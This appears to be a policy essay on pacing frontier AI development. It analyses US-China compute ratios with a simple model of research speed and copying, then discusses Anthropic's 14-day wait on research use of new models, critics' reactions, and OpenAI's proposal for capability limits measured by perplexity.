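Amodei wanted the United States to seek agreements with China while keeping its export controls. In November, the two leaders reached their military agreement in Shenzhen even though the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad three days before the meeting. But China gave up very little in that agreement. It would probably ask for much more, perhaps including chips, in return for slowing down its laboratories.

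### What nine times the compute can buy

Even if China won't slow down, the United States might be able to do so without losing its lead. Parrack, writing for Forethought in October, assumed that pacing was good for safety and asked how it would affect American national security. One example of pacing is to cap the compute that laboratories use for research, while letting everyone keep using AI as much as they like.

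Parrack thinks the American lead in compute matters more than the lead in research that people usually look at. American laboratories are only a few months ahead in research, but the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and he expects that advantage to last for years. More compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good.

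His figures fit a simple rule in which research speed grows with the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.9. Under that rule, an American laboratory could use 57% of its compute for research, which is twice what its Chinese counterpart uses, and work about 1.4 times as fast. It could devote the remaining 43% to safety and security while its lead kept growing.

If American research were already 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the American lead should grow by almost 11 months' worth of Chinese progress every year, but the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. Parrack's estimate may be too high for the present, since he expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research. China may also be keeping up by copying.

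A small model shows why this matters. Measure progress in months of work at the Chinese laboratory's own pace. The Chinese laboratory makes one month of progress each month by itself and also copies a fixed share k of whatever lead the Americans have. If the American laboratory works at speed u, the lead L changes each month by

u − 1 − kL

and settles where this is zero, at L = (u − 1)/k. With u at 1.9, a steady lead of six months implies that k is 0.15, so the Chinese laboratory copies 15% of the gap each month. The table gives the lead that results from other values.

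| American research speed | China copies 15% of the gap each month | China copies 7.5% of the gap each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1.45 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1 | The lead fades away, halving about every 5 months | The lead fades away, halving about every 9 months |

If American laboratories halved the copying, they could give up half of their advantage in speed and still stay six months ahead. Good security would therefore let them be much more cautious. But they could not slow all the way to China's speed, as Parrack suggests they might, because even a little copying would eventually erase the lead.

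The model also weakens the claim that slowing down simply helps China. At a steady lead of six months, both laboratories advance at 1.9, and almost half of the Chinese laboratory's progress comes from copying. When the American laboratory slows to 1.45, the Chinese one has less to copy and eventually slows to 1.45 too. The American lead is smaller, but both countries reach dangerous AI later.

Real copying is less regular than this. Chinese developers can distill only the models they can access, so an American company could also reduce distillation by keeping its best model private, though it would lose customers. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy most of it overnight, and he wants laboratories to use the time gained by pacing to improve their security. A laboratory that slows down before it is secure may have less of a lead to give up than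 it thought.

### How the compute argument could fail

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. If the leading Chinese laboratory has a quarter of China's compute, an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much as that laboratory would have slightly less than a single project that used all of China's. The United States' nine-to-one advantage in compute would then do little for any one American company unless the companies merged their work, which Aschenbrenner expected but they have not done. China has not made a concerted effort to pool its chips either, and foreigners would probably notice if it did, so the United States might have time to respond.

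Export controls might also fail. If China doubled its compute relative to America's, each American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and by the same square-root rule its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as China's. This seems a more immediate worry than pooling, because the American government could loosen the controls itself. It licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to China in the first half of 2026, and most were kept out by the Chinese government. Anyone who wants to pace AI for several years has to assume that American export policy will be steadier.

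The United States might also lose its lead by accident. Governments can estimate how many chips a rival has, but a better training method can stay secret until it produces a better model. In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 surprised people who thought that American laboratories were pulling away. If China got three months ahead, an American laboratory that worked 1.9 times as fast would need a little over three months to catch up. But Parrack's estimate of 1.9 assumes that both have equally good AI researchers, which would no longer be true. Three months might also be too long if China were in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

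Such an accident is a reason to slow down in a way that a country can reverse. Capping research compute is easier to reverse than closing data centres or cancelling their construction, because the chips remain available and the laboratory could quickly return to full speed.

The same chips would be useful in the meantime. Parrack expects the United States to run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if the two countries' models were equally good, which would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. He calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for other uses (8.5 against 0.5, where China's total is 1). Even if three American laboratories each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would be 15. This is reassuring about the economy but less so about cyberattacks,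 where one missed flaw can matter more than having many defenders.

Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow the United States down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and rushing can take longer than working at a steady pace. He may be right about OpenAI. But if careful companies usually finished first, each would have a selfish reason to be careful, and nobody would need Amodei's agreements. It is more likely that haste sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't, and that companies under pressure take the risk.

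### Fourteen days

On November 30, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier generally. He noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had meanwhile recommended steps similar to his for evaluators across the industry. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

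Anthropic would begin alone, with a small experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future AI more capable, and the wait could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's main reasons, quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

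The two-week wait sets Anthropic back by less than two weeks, because people and older models keep working. If the new model would make research 20% faster, Anthropic loses a little over two days. If it would double the speed, Anthropic loses seven. Even a three-month lead could easily absorb that loss, but the wait also provides little extra time. The six-week delay is probably the larger sacrifice, and it shows that a company near the front will sometimes slow down without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

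Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the 14 days barely deserved comment. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrected the slower speed from 50 to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would go through six more generations before reaching the critical level, so waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total.

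In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but disagreed about how much time safety needs. Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks nobody is just a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence, so making the risks that small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is nowhere near that long. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the related complaint that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

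How much a lead helps depends on whether Amodei or Lifland is right. In the example with a six-month lead, the United States could add some months of safety work without China's agreement, and perhaps a year or more if it stopped most copying and kept its advantage in chips. That might be enough on Amodei's view, but if Lifland is right, no lead the United States is likely to have would be enough, and a country that raced to get one would have given up years of possible safety research.

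Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the Chinese government seemed determined to race no matter what, and then as slowly as possible without losing. But a pause during negotiations would use up the lead that the United States would need if the talks failed, so he would have to know when to give up on them. Inspectors might also learn industrial secrets while checking that both countries kept their promises.

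### A limit on how capable AI may become

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of restraint. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and to raise each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman also expected the limits to rise as people became more capable.

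A limit on capability avoids one difficulty with a speed limit, since a developer that is slow but careless would still have to stop at the threshold. But somebody has to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text of N words the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

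(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, a model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that no model could go below.

But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, can make it much better at writing software or carrying out long projects without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a far more dangerous system.

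Laboratories could instead base the limits on a wider set of tests, such as how well a model can hack or do AI research unaided. But an agreement among American laboratories would not bind Chinese ones, which is a harder problem. In 2026 William MacAskill, a philosopher known for his work on humanity's long-term future, proposed a global convention, which could in principle include them. Chinese companies publish many of their models, and anyone can test whether those stay within a limit. It would be harder to test the models that a company, Chinese or American, keeps for its own research.
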